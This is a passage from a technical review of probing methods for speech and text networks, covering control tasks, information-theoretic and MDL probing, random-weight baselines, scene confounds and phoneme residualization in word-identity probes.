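The best-known check on the probe comes from research on written text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. The probes' input was vectors from ELMo, a recurrent text network. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurs. ELMo has no reason to encode these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

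selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity is used almost entirely for memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, did not consistently help. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights each did.

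Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, and that the probe uses the word to predict its part of speech.

This control does not work for word probes, because recognising the word is a shortcut in the part-of-speech test but is exactly what a word probe tests. If a researcher shuffled the labels of a word-identity probe, so that the right answer for "dog" became "sand", the new task would be exactly as hard as the old one, and selectivity would be about zero for any encoder. Giving each caption a random label doesn't help either, because no probe could predict such labels for new captions.

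A probe tested on new captions can't score well by memorising old ones. The greater danger is that Merkx and colleagues' probe scores too low because it has so many weights. The average word on their list occurs about 190 times in the corpus, and about 140 of these occurrences should fall in the training captions. The probe fits 2,048 weights to those occurrences, so it can easily pick up chance patterns that don't recur in new captions.

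Some researchers have used the term selectivity more loosely. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (2022) compares word probes on four speech networks with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent word, and infers high selectivity from the large gap. The gap shows that the vectors are informative, but it does not measure how much the probes could have memorised. A more direct check is to simplify the probe. When Tanibata and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their phoneme probe, the gain in HuBERT's top three layers between the two training stages grew from 0.13 to 0.16, so the hidden layer had not produced the gain.

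### Random labels do not isolate the probe

Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by comparing GPT-2, which is also a text network, with a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights. On the random tags, the accuracy of a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.6% with GPT-2 to 45.7% with the copy, and that of a linear probe fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. Accuracy on this control task therefore depends on the vectors too, since a probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the vectors make "dog" easy to recognise.

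Ranking the methods by selectivity was also misleading. Li and colleagues had developed an alternative to probes in which GPT-2 itself outputs the label after a learned prefix. On the random copy, this method was barely more accurate than guessing the most common part of speech (13.1% against 12.6%), so it evidently learns little by itself. Yet on the trained network it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for the linear probe.

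Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, but memorising is part of knowing a language. Their example is word learning, so the objection is especially relevant to word probes.

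### Information and effort

Pimentel and colleagues propose to measure mutual information instead, the amount by which a vector R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the word occurs when the vector is unknown, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty when it is known. For a word that occurs in 10% of captions, H(T) is 0.47 bits per caption. If a probe's average cross-entropy on new captions is 0.30 bits, the vector carries at least 0.47 − 0.30 = 0.17 bits about the word. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so by this reasoning researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

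To put the result in context, Pimentel and colleagues use a control function c, which removes something from the vector. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

In their experiments, the control function c replaced each vector from BERT with a fixed vector for the same word, which removed the context. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with the fixed vectors and 0.23 with BERT's. The gain of 0.16 bits is only 4.4% of the initial 3.61. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so such estimates can be rough. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), control functions and control tasks are equivalent for choosing a probe if both are randomised.

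Mutual information has a more basic problem, which Pimentel and colleagues prove themselves. If a network never gives two sentences the same vectors, the vectors can in principle be converted back into the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information as the sentence does. The same argument applies to speech. A network with random weights will almost always give different recordings different vectors, so in theory the vectors contain as much information about the words as the recording does. Training can, however, change how easily a probe extracts the words. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction" but do not define a measure of it.

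*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a measure based on a sender who has the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But the receiver doesn't have the trained classifier, so the total must also include the bits needed to learn it.

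Their online code does this by sending the labels in blocks:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors).

The first t₁ labels, each with K possible values, are sent without a classifier. The sender and receiver then train the same classifier p_i on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. If two layers allow the same final accuracy, the one that needs far fewer examples to reach it gets the shorter code. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to specify the probe's weights, with more bits for more precise weights. The two versions gave similar results.

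With ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The online code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison for this layer with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the random tags was never shorter.

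Code length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech test, probes scored 97.8% on ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7% on a random layer, but the code for the random layer was 53% longer. The random network still had ELMo's trained word vectors at the bottom, an advantage a random speech encoder does not have.

Researchers still use this method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies it to text networks, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include selectivity and probe complexity in their survey of current interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For word presence, the method would show whether a probe needs thirty or three hundred examples of "brown", which a final AUC does not measure.

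### Phonemes in trained and random speech networks

The most thorough comparison of trained and random speech encoders concerns phonemes. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, point out that earlier phoneme studies, including the one by Alishahi and colleagues in 2017, had not reported results for networks with random weights. They tested three networks, each with trained and with random weights:

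- a speech-image model with the architecture of Merkx and colleagues, but four GRU layers instead of three, trained on Flickr8K;
- a transcription network with a similar encoder, also trained on Flickr8K, whose GRU layers run only forwards;
- a transcription network with 12 transformer layers, trained on LibriSpeech.

The recurrent transcription network gets 24.4% of words wrong. The researchers kept it as close as possible to the speech-image model so that the two would differ mainly in their training objective.

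They applied two methods at two time scales. The frame-level probe is a linear classifier that predicts the phoneme at a single time step. The utterance-level probe has the same design as the 460-word probe, with phonemes in place of words. Its input is either a plain average over frames or a weighted average whose weights they trained together with the probe. They measured success as relative error reduction, as in the 2017 homonym test.

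The other method, representational similarity analysis, works like the 2017 test with edit similarity, but with phonemes in place of letters. It correlates the cosine similarity of two recordings' pooled vectors with the similarity of their phoneme strings a and b,

sim(a, b) = 1 − Levenshtein(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where the Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. With a plain average, this method trains nothing, so there is no probe to contribute to the score. Its frame-level version only records whether two frames have the same phoneme.

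In the speech-image model, frame-level probes scored nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones at every layer. With pooled vectors, the trained network scored higher than the random one from the first recurrent layer onwards, and similarity analysis showed the same pattern. Results for the recurrent transcription network were similar, with higher scores for the utterance-level probes. In the transformer, training made a clear difference to frame-level probe scores as well. Frame-level similarity analysis gave low correlations throughout, possibly because so few pairs of frames share a phoneme.

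Chrupała and colleagues note that, from the frame-level probe alone, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes. They recommend always testing a network with random weights, using more than one method, and adding utterance-level tests to frame-level ones. They also found trained pooling weights more erratic than plain averages.

In the utterance-level tests, phonemes were easiest to detect from layers 3 and 4 of the speech-image model, whereas in the 2017 tests on single syllables they were easiest to detect from the lowest recurrent layers. One possible reason is that a probe can infer the phoneme /s/ from a pooled vector that encodes the word "sand". Word information can therefore raise a phoneme score, just as phoneme information can raise a word score.

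### Why random recurrence helps and averaging hurts

In a recurrent layer with random weights, the vector at time t is a random mixture of the layer below at time t and the same layer at time t − 1. The mixture recombines the input features in many ways and adds information about the preceding sound. Both can help a linear classifier, and the effect builds up with depth. Engineers use this effect deliberately in echo state networks, where they train only the classifier on top of a random recurrent network.

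A random transformer layer instead mixes in all time steps at once. According to Chrupała and colleagues, this makes its vectors nearly random from the first layer, so phoneme scores in their random transformer stayed flat across layers.

Averaging over a whole recording removes the random recurrent network's advantage, because its activations largely cancel and leave vectors close to zero. In a simple example, one dimension has the value 1 or −1 in every frame, and "brown" covers 30 of a caption's 300 frames. If training has made the value 1 in all 30, the word adds 0.10 to the average. If the 30 values are random, they typically shift it by only √30/300, or about 0.02. The other 270 frames, if their values are random, shift it by about 0.05 either way, so in this dimension the word stands out only in the trained network.

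But averaging does not hurt every property. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), Mohamed, Liu and colleagues trained frame-level probes on HuBERT and on CPC, a recurrent speech model, both with random weights. Speaker identity became easier to decode in later layers. They suspect that these layers in effect average over more of the recording, which helps with a property that stays the same throughout. Speakers were harder to identify from the later layers of the trained wav2vec 2.0 than from the random networks.

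A baseline for one property can't be used as the baseline for another. Tanibata and colleagues' earliest checkpoint, taken after 100 updates, is close to an untrained baseline. Probes for whether a speaker's pitch is high or low already had an F1 score of about 0.74 at that checkpoint, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 at the end of training, while probes for phoneme identity started at about 0.18.

Random weights also control only for the architecture. A trained network could beat them by learning to process sound in general, without learning anything specific to speech. The environmental-sound network used by de Heer Kloots and colleagues is a stricter baseline. It showed some ability to detect patterns in sequences of non-speech sounds, and after fine-tuning it classified acoustic scenes reasonably well. For a speech-image model, a comparable baseline would be an encoder trained with the same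 loss on the same captions, but paired with the wrong photographs, so that the photographs would not help it distinguish "dog" from "boat".

### The baseline for the 460-word probe

The input baseline of Merkx and colleagues, a single untrained GRU layer, had an AUC of only 0.54 with MFCCs and 0.57 with MBN features. The probe on this baseline has as many weights as the probe on the second trained layer and learns from the same word labels, with the same imbalance between present and absent words. These factors therefore can't explain the second layer's AUC of 0.80 or 0.86. The baseline scores also include any effect of one random recurrent layer.

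Testing one random layer does not show how a stack of them would score. The fair comparison for layer 2 is a random layer 2 on top of a random layer 1, and likewise for layer 3 and the attention layer. The 2020 results suggest that such a stack would also score low, because pooled phoneme scores separated trained from random weights in a very similar network. But those results concern phonemes, not words, and Merkx and colleagues did not report word scores for a fully random encoder.

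Cancellation alone may not explain the baseline's low score. It shrinks the averaged vector towards zero, but the researchers then scaled that vector to length 1, so the shrinking should not matter by itself. The more likely problem is that what remains after averaging depends mostly on other things, such as the speaker or the background noise. Researchers could check this by subtracting the average vector of all captions before scaling. If the baseline's score rose sharply, training would account for less of the 0.80 than it seems to.

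### Guessing a word from the scene

An untrained baseline can't show whether a trained encoder has learned words or scenes. A probe can predict "sand" from a vector that encodes "beach", even if the vector doesn't encode the word "sand". This is likely when the encoder was trained to match speech with photographs, because that training rewards it for representing what the picture shows.

An invented example shows how high such a probe could score. Suppose 400 of 10,000 captions describe beaches, and 120 of those contain "sand", as do 30 captions about other places. A probe that detects only beaches flags 80% of the captions with "sand" and 2.8% of those without it. For a probe with only two possible outputs,

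AUC = (1 + share of present cases flagged − share of absent cases flagged) / 2,

which gives 0.89. That is higher than any score Merkx and colleagues reported, although the vector contains nothing about the word "sand" itself.

The balanced test from 2017 doesn't prevent this either. Its absent words came from other captions, so many would not fit the scene. If a caption is about a beach, a probe can use that topic to classify "sand" as present and "kitchen" as absent.

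Speech networks trained with image tags do make such errors. In *Visually grounded learning of keyword prediction from untranscribed speech* (2017), an image classifier supplies likely words for each photograph, and a speech network learns to predict them from the spoken caption. Of the ten recordings the network ranked highest for a keyword, more than 50% contained it, and more than 80% were at least related to it in meaning. For example, the network confused "boys" with "children". *Semantic speech retrieval with a visually grounded model of untranscribed speech* (2017) treats this as useful, because a search for "sidewalk" should also find a caption about a couple window-shopping on a Paris street.

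Locating a keyword within a recording shows the confusion more directly. Olaleye and Kamper (2021), in *Attention-Based Keyword Localisation in Speech using Visual Grounding*, found that many of the wrongly located words were related in meaning to the keyword, such as "backstroke" for "swimming". *Visually Grounded Keyword Detection and Localisation for Low-Resource Languages* (2023) lists similar cases, including "surfer" for "ocean" and "pool" for "swimming". The network did locate "black", "soccer" and "tree" well.

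*Keyword localisation in untranscribed speech using visually grounded speech models* (2022) describes a network that correctly detected "air" in a caption but scored highest at the word "snowboarder", which often occurs in the same captions as "air". A word-presence test would count this as a success. The paper's networks learned from image tags, so they may rely on scenes more than Merkx and colleagues' encoder does, but that encoder also learned from photographs.

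Chrupała and colleagues controlled for visual similarity in their 2020 study. Captions of similar pictures tend to use similar words, and therefore similar phonemes, so a network that encoded only the picture could still do well in their similarity analysis. They used regression to predict the similarity of two phoneme strings (Y) from the similarity of the photographs (Z), then added the similarity of the network's vectors (X):

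R²_partial = (e_Z − e_{X+Z}) / e_Z,

where e_Z is the squared error with the photographs alone and e_{X+Z} is the error with both. If the error falls from 100 to 90, the vectors account for 10% of what the photographs left unexplained. In the top recurrent layers of the speech-image model, the vectors still made a substantial contribution. These layers therefore encode something about the sound of a caption beyond what its photograph explains.

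This control is limited because it measures photographs by the features of an image classifier, which may miss details that people mention. It also covers whole phoneme strings, not single words, so it doesn't rule out that the encoder represents the sound of "dog" well but supports a correct guess of "sand" only by indicating a beach.

### A proposed test with captions of the same photograph

Flickr8K has five captions for each photograph, which allows a stricter test. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. For each word, a researcher would take the test photographs for which some captions contain the word and others do not. One person might describe a dog running "across the sand" and another a dog running "by the sea". The score for photograph i is

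A_i = (number of pairs in which the caption with the word gets the higher output) / (number of pairs),

where each pair consists of one caption with the word and one without it. If the caption with "sand" gets an output of 0.4 and the other four get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then A_i is 0.75. A probe that detects only the scene would average about 0.5, however high its ordinary AUC. The 1,000 test photographs should have about 24 captions with each word on average. That is too few to judge most words separately, but enough for an average over all 460.

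People describing the same photograph still choose different details, so a caption with "sand" may be more likely to mention waves. Synthesised captions that differ in a single word would remove this link. The synonym test of 2017 came close to this, and its classifiers succeeded at every recurrent layer, so those layers must encode more than the scene. But the researchers trained those classifiers to separate two synonyms. An ordinary word-presence probe learns from all captions and may rely on the scene even where the sound of the word is available.

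The proposed test could therefore use two kinds of probe. Applying the existing probe to same-photograph pairs would show how much of the published score depends on the scene. Training a new probe on such pairs would show whether the word can be decoded with the scene held constant. The new probe could use the difference between the two vectors to predict which caption contains the word, as sigmoid(w · (h₁ − h₂)), so that anything the vectors share cancels out. With 2,048 weights and only about 140 training captions for an average word, it would need a strong penalty on large weights. The results would be most reliable for the most frequent of the 460 words.

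## Separating word identity from sounds, meaning and grammar

Comparing captions of the same photograph holds the scene constant, but a probe can still identify a word by its sounds. Few English words share all their phonemes in the same order, so a layer that encoded only phonemes would give a probe nearly all it needs to identify the word. Huo and Dunbar describe this problem using the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a form and what it stands for. A spoken "cat" is an instance of both the sequence /kæt/ and a noun for a furry animal, and a probe trained on word labels can succeed by detecting either. Finding a word's meaning or part of speech in a layer doesn't show that the layer encodes more than phonemes, because both can be predicted from the word, and the word can be predicted from its phonemes.

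### How phonemes alone can pass a word test

An average phoneme lasts about 65 milliseconds, or roughly three frames. Each frame encodes more than its own sound, which alone could not identify many words. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*. To find a direction for voicing (the vocal cord vibration that distinguishes /b/ from /p/), they subtracted the average vector of voiceless consonants from that of voiced ones. They then grouped the frames by the voicing of the previous or next phoneme and computed a direction for each position.

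The directions for different positions were nearly at right angles, so a frame can separately encode that the current sound is voiced and that the previous one is not. The researchers also found directions for sounds two phonemes away, but these were shorter, so frames encode more distant sounds more weakly.

A linear probe can identify a word by adding up such traces. In the middle of "cat", its score for that word could be

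score("cat") = [previous = /k/] + [current = /æ/] + [next = /t/],

where each bracket is 1 if the frame matches and 0 if it doesn't. "Cat" then scores 3, while "bat" and "cap" score 2. The probe gives the right answer, although the network has encoded three sounds and no word.

### Subtracting the phonemes

Huo and Dunbar tested this explanation on the 12-layer versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Alignments gave each frame one of 8,217 word labels, or a label for silence, and one of 42 phoneme labels. Their method, residualization, subtracts from each vector the part that a regression can predict from the phoneme:

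1. Rescale every dimension of a layer's vectors to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme: x̂ = Bz + c, where z has a 1 for the frame's phoneme and 0 everywhere else.
3. Subtract the prediction, leaving the residual r = x − x̂.
4. Train a linear softmax probe to name the word from r, and compare it with the same probe on x.
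5. Repeat the procedure with longer units: diphones, which add the left or the right neighbour, and triphones, which add both.

The regression's prediction for a phoneme is close to the average vector of its frames. If a phoneme has n frames with average m, and the overall average is 0, the regression subtracts about n/(n + α) · m, where α is the strength of the penalty. Huo and Dunbar searched values of α from 0.0001 to 1. With α = 1, the regression removes 99.9% of the average for a unit with 1,000 frames, but only 75% for a unit with three.

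"Cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes in opposite order, so they make a convenient example. Suppose a network uses one dimension for the phoneme and another for the word:

| Word | Phoneme | Vector | Average for the phoneme | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | /k/ | (6, 1) | (6, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | /æ/ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | /t/ | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| tack | /t/ | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, −1) |
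| tack | /æ/ | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| tack | /k/ | (6, −1) | (6, 0) | (0, −1) |

The subtraction removes the phoneme and leaves the word. But a network that encodes only sounds could produce the same two rows for /æ/ if its second dimension were 1 before /t/ and −1 before /k/. A word probe would still succeed on these frames after the phoneme was removed, so the test needs longer units. Subtracting the average for the triphone k-æ-t, here (0, 1), leaves (0, 0).

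Triphone subtraction can also remove too much. In this example, k-æ-t occurs only in "cat", so its average is the average for the word, and subtracting it removes the word's identity even if the network encodes it. Huo and Dunbar therefore fitted the regression without any frame whose phoneme, diphone or triphone contained the whole word. They would include k-æ-t frames from "category" but not from "cat".

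### Word accuracy after the subtraction

With the original vectors, the probe could identify few words from the output of the convolutional layers. Accuracy rose sharply in the transformer layers and peaked at just over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting phonemes did not change this pattern. Subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the earlier layers.

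Subtracting triphones reduced accuracy substantially in most layers. In the four best layers the results were mixed, with a large drop for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy for these words was still well above two baselines. The first baseline, always naming the most common word of the right length, would be correct for 14.9% of frames in three-phoneme words, 0.4% in four-phoneme words and 0.1% in five-phoneme words. The second, naming the word that a triphone most often belongs to, would be correct for 50.3% of frames. That figure covers words of all lengths, so it is only a rough baseline for any one length.

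Huo and Dunbar conclude that these layers represent words as units. Almost any frame of a word seems to contain something like a label for the whole word. HuBERT's training does not obviously require this, since a hidden span of 200 milliseconds covers only about three phonemes and each target describes a single frame.

The drop after triphone removal probably overstates how much the probe relied on sounds. A triphone that occurs once in the recordings has about three frames. If the regression includes those frames, their average also reflects the speaker, sentence and word, so subtracting it removes most of the information a probe could use. Huo and Dunbar accept this kind of error because it makes their test harder to pass.

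Removing too little is a greater problem, and it mainly affects short words. If k-æ-t never occurred in a longer word, the regression would have no frames to learn its average from and would subtract nothing specific to it. When the researchers put the excluded frames back, accuracy fell substantially for words of up to two phonemes in the diphone test and for three-phoneme words in the triphone test. Words of four or more phonemes are better evidence because they don't fit inside a triphone.

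Even for longer words, the triphone does not account for all the sounds. In the middle of "kitchen", it covers the three central phonemes but not the /k/ or the /n/. Those are two positions away, a distance at which Choi and colleagues still found a weak trace of a phoneme. Huo and Dunbar did not test longer sequences because most are too rare for a reliable regression. They also acknowledge that a network might gather enough context to identify a word without representing that word in the same way each time. Their result shows that word information goes beyond the local triphone, but not that it is independent of the word's sounds.

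### Checking that the phonemes are gone

Huo and Dunbar also trained probes to identify the phoneme, both before and after subtracting it. Always choosing the most common phoneme would be correct 11.6% of the time.

| Network | Vectors | Convolutional output | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | Original | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
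| HuBERT | Phonemes subtracted | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Original | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Phonemes subtracted | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The subtraction works well in the layers that matter most for words. It largely fails in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, so high word accuracy there would be weak evidence that those layers encode words as distinct from sounds.

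A theorem helps explain the remaining 26% to 29% phoneme accuracy in the middle layers. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe trained with any convex loss, including cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average vector. Subtracting each phoneme's exact average would make every average zero, but Huo and Dunbar left one-phoneme words such as "a" out of their regression, so the averages they subtracted were slightly wrong. When they included those words, phoneme accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both networks.

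In HuBERT's convolutional output, phonemes unexpectedly became easier to identify after the subtraction. The procedure uses the true phoneme label to shift all frames of a phoneme by the same amount, and this shift can itself reveal the label. Suppose one dimension is 10 in 10% of phoneme A's frames and 20% of phoneme B's frames, and 0 otherwise. If A and B are equally common, the best threshold classifies 55% of the frames correctly. Subtracting the averages, 1 for A and 2 for B, gives A the values −1 and 9, and B the values −2 and 8. Both averages are now zero, but a threshold at −1.5 classifies 90% of the frames correctly. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns the training loss, not accuracy.

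EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* similarly warns that erasing a property using its true label can make the property easier for a nonlinear classifier to extract. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Confound-leakage* that removing a confound can leak information. In an extreme case, when Huo and Dunbar skipped the rescaling step, their linear probe identified phonemes from the convolutional output with an accuracy of 1.00, presumably because the values are distributed differently for each phoneme.

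Such leakage probably does not explain the word results after phoneme removal. HuBERT's convolutional output leaks the most phoneme information, yet word accuracy there remains low. From layer 3 to layer 10, phoneme accuracy after subtraction is nearly constant while word accuracy changes a lot, so the two probes seem to rely on different information. However, the published check covers only single phonemes. Leaked triphones would be more serious, because a triphone alone identifies the word in about half of all frames.

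### Frames from the same spoken word

Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, training a probe on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth, five times. They do not say whether they split the data by frame, utterance or speaker, and the choice could change what the result means.

Suppose a spoken "cat" lasts 0.4 seconds and covers 20 frames. If each frame goes to a random fold, the training data for a test frame will include, on average, 15 of the other 19. Some of those frames are only 20 milliseconds away and have almost the same vector. The probe has about 6.3 million weights (768 × 8,218), so it could learn to recognise this moment in this recording, with its speaker and sentence, and classify the test frame correctly without learning anything about other recordings of "cat".

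Subtracting phonemes would not prevent this, because the vector would still contain information about the speaker and the sentence. The problem could produce the pattern Huo and Dunbar found, since transformer layers mix more of the surrounding sentence into each frame than convolutional layers do.

The accuracy on long words hints at which split Huo and Dunbar used. If a word occurs only once in the recordings, a probe can name it correctly only if it was trained on other frames of the same spoken word. In ordinary prose, about half of the distinct words occur only once, and long words tend to be rare. Huo and Dunbar report fairly high accuracy for long words, which would be hard to achieve if they had kept all frames of an utterance on the same side of the split. A split by frame therefore seems more likely, though the paper doesn't settle the question.

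Pasad and colleagues reduced each spoken word to a single vector, which could fall into only one part of the data, so their correlations avoid this problem. They also found word identity in the middle and upper layers, but did not subtract phonemes. Repeating the residualization with whole speakers held out, and scoring only words that occur in both training and test data, would show how much of the 90% remains.

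### Finding words after removing phonemes

A second experiment by Huo and Dunbar doesn't depend on the folds, because it trains no word classifier. They took layer 9 of HuBERT, cut the speech wherever neighbouring frames differed sharply, and grouped the segments into 13,967 clusters. They did this with three settings of the boundary detector, one from earlier work and two they chose to maximise the original vectors' score on one measure.

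| Boundary settings | Vectors | Edit distance within clusters | F1 for whole words | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier work | Original | 0.508 | 0.162 | 0.513 |
| | Phonemes subtracted | 0.463 | 0.169 | 0.513 |
| | Triphones subtracted | 0.556 | 0.136 | 0.474 |
| Best edit distance | Original | 0.443 | 0.175 | 0.249 |
| | Phonemes subtracted | 0.439 | 0.178 | 0.258 |
| | Triphones subtracted | 0.561 | 0.138 | 0.159 |
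| Best R-value | Original | 0.527 | 0.166 | 0.531 |
| | Phonemes subtracted | 0.478 | 0.175 | 0.537 |
| | Triphones subtracted | 0.572 | 0.124 | 0.467 |

Removing phoneme information from the vectors lowered the edit distance, meaning that the members of each cluster had more similar phonemes. This surprising result would make sense if each frame also carries information specific to its word. That information would then make up a larger share of what remains, bringing recordings of the same word closer together.

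The gains are small, and the system still gets both boundaries right for few words. Removing triphones made every score worse. Huo and Dunbar suggest that phoneme order helps to locate word boundaries, since some sequences are much more common within words than between them. The experiment needs the true phoneme labels, which are not available for the untranscribed speech such systems are meant for. Huo and Dunbar present it as support for their main result, not as a practical method.

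### Near-homophones and synonyms

In an earlier study, *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector for "dog" lies closer to that for "dig", which sounds similar, or "puppy", which means something similar. They counted two words as near-homophones if the edit distance between their phoneme sequences was at most 0.4 times the length of the longer sequence. Only 0.1% of random word pairs are that close. They took synonyms from WordNet.

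The researchers cut each word out of its recording before passing it through the network, so the rest of the sentence could not affect its vector. They then averaged the word's frames to get that vector and computed cosine similarities between words. In every layer of the six networks they tested, near-homophones were closer together than synonyms. Synonyms were still closer together than random pairs, even when one word was English and the other came from another language.

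The synonym list may exaggerate the difference. It includes all words in a WordNet group as synonyms, and one of the groups for "study" also contains "read" and "take". Such pairs are much less alike in meaning than "dog" and "puppy". Cutting a word out of its sentence also removes the context that a network could use to identify the intended sense.

Huo and Dunbar object that cosine similarity uses all dimensions at once, so large differences in sound could hide a well-encoded meaning, just as differences between speakers can hide the word. Choi, Pasad and colleagues acknowledge this possibility themselves. When they passed whole utterances through the network, all word pairs became about equally similar, though earlier work had recovered word information from vectors produced this way.

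The two studies are therefore compatible. Distances matter because many speech systems cluster frames by distance and use the cluster numbers as input, and these clusters will mostly reflect sound.

Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, searched for the part of a vector that distinguishes words. For each layer of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, they trained a linear map that brings frames of the same word together and pushes frames of different words apart. They tested it with analogies such as "daughter is to daughters as own is to owns", computing

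predicted vector = "daughters" − "daughter" + "own"

and ranking all 334,008 spoken words in their data by their distance from the result. A random word pair in place of "daughter" and "daughters" put the right answer at about rank 94,000.

The original and mapped vectors both did far better than that, and both did best at layer 8. But the original vectors were more sensitive to grammar. Using a noun pair to predict a verb, or the reverse, worsened their average rank by 34.7 places, compared with 7.1 for the mapped vectors. Results can therefore depend on whether a test uses the whole vector or only its most word-specific part.

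Even the directions that best separate words can reflect patterns of form, so the word-specific part isn't purely lexical either. After the mapping, the plural ending of "daughters" also predicted "besides" from "beside", where the "s" is not an inflection. It made little difference whether the ending was pronounced /s/, as in "lips", or /z/. Given "bay", the analogy predicted "bays" over "base", whose final /s/ breaks the English rule for such endings. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that this part of the vector follows a regularity in how English words are related by sound, rather than separate categories of sound and grammar.

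High scores on practical tasks don't show that a network encodes meaning. Networks like these reach over 99% accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands, where the task is to identify which of 31 intents a spoken command to a device expresses. Choi, Pasad and colleagues trained a decision tree on a bag of words, a count of the words in each command. It scored 100%, and scored 100% again when tested on new speakers. A model can therefore solve the task by knowing which words occurred, without any information about what they mean.

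### Words that sound the same

Homophones control for sound more strictly. In the 2017 speech-image network, tests with homophones had already shown that context can separate two words with the same pronunciation. De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran a version of this test on their Dutch networks without training a classifier. They took three recordings, A, B and X, with the same phonetic transcription. Only A and X also had the same spelling. The network passed if the vector for X was closer to A's than to B's, so guessing would score 50%.

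Many of the Dutch pairs are two forms of one word, such as "brigade" and its plural "brigaden", so telling them apart depends more on grammar than on vocabulary. De Heer Kloots and colleagues warn that homophones can differ slightly in pronunciation, so a network might pass the test partly by sound.

French has many such pairs, like "livre" (book) and "livres" (books), because the plural "s" is silent. A listener can tell them apart by the article, "le" or "les". *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the article or pronoun contributes to the frames of the ambiguous word, in 1,000 recordings that every network had transcribed correctly. In two wav2vec 2.0 networks fine-tuned to transcribe French, these frames took up information from the article or pronoun. In one of them, this happened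 mostly in the middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In Whisper, it happened little in the encoder and mainly in the decoder, which has access to the words it has already transcribed.

The vector for "livres" in a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 can therefore differ from the vector for "livre" even if the two sound identical. The difference goes beyond the word's own sounds, but it reflects grammatical number, and the networks had learned from written French, which marks number.

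### Grammar, or just a list of words

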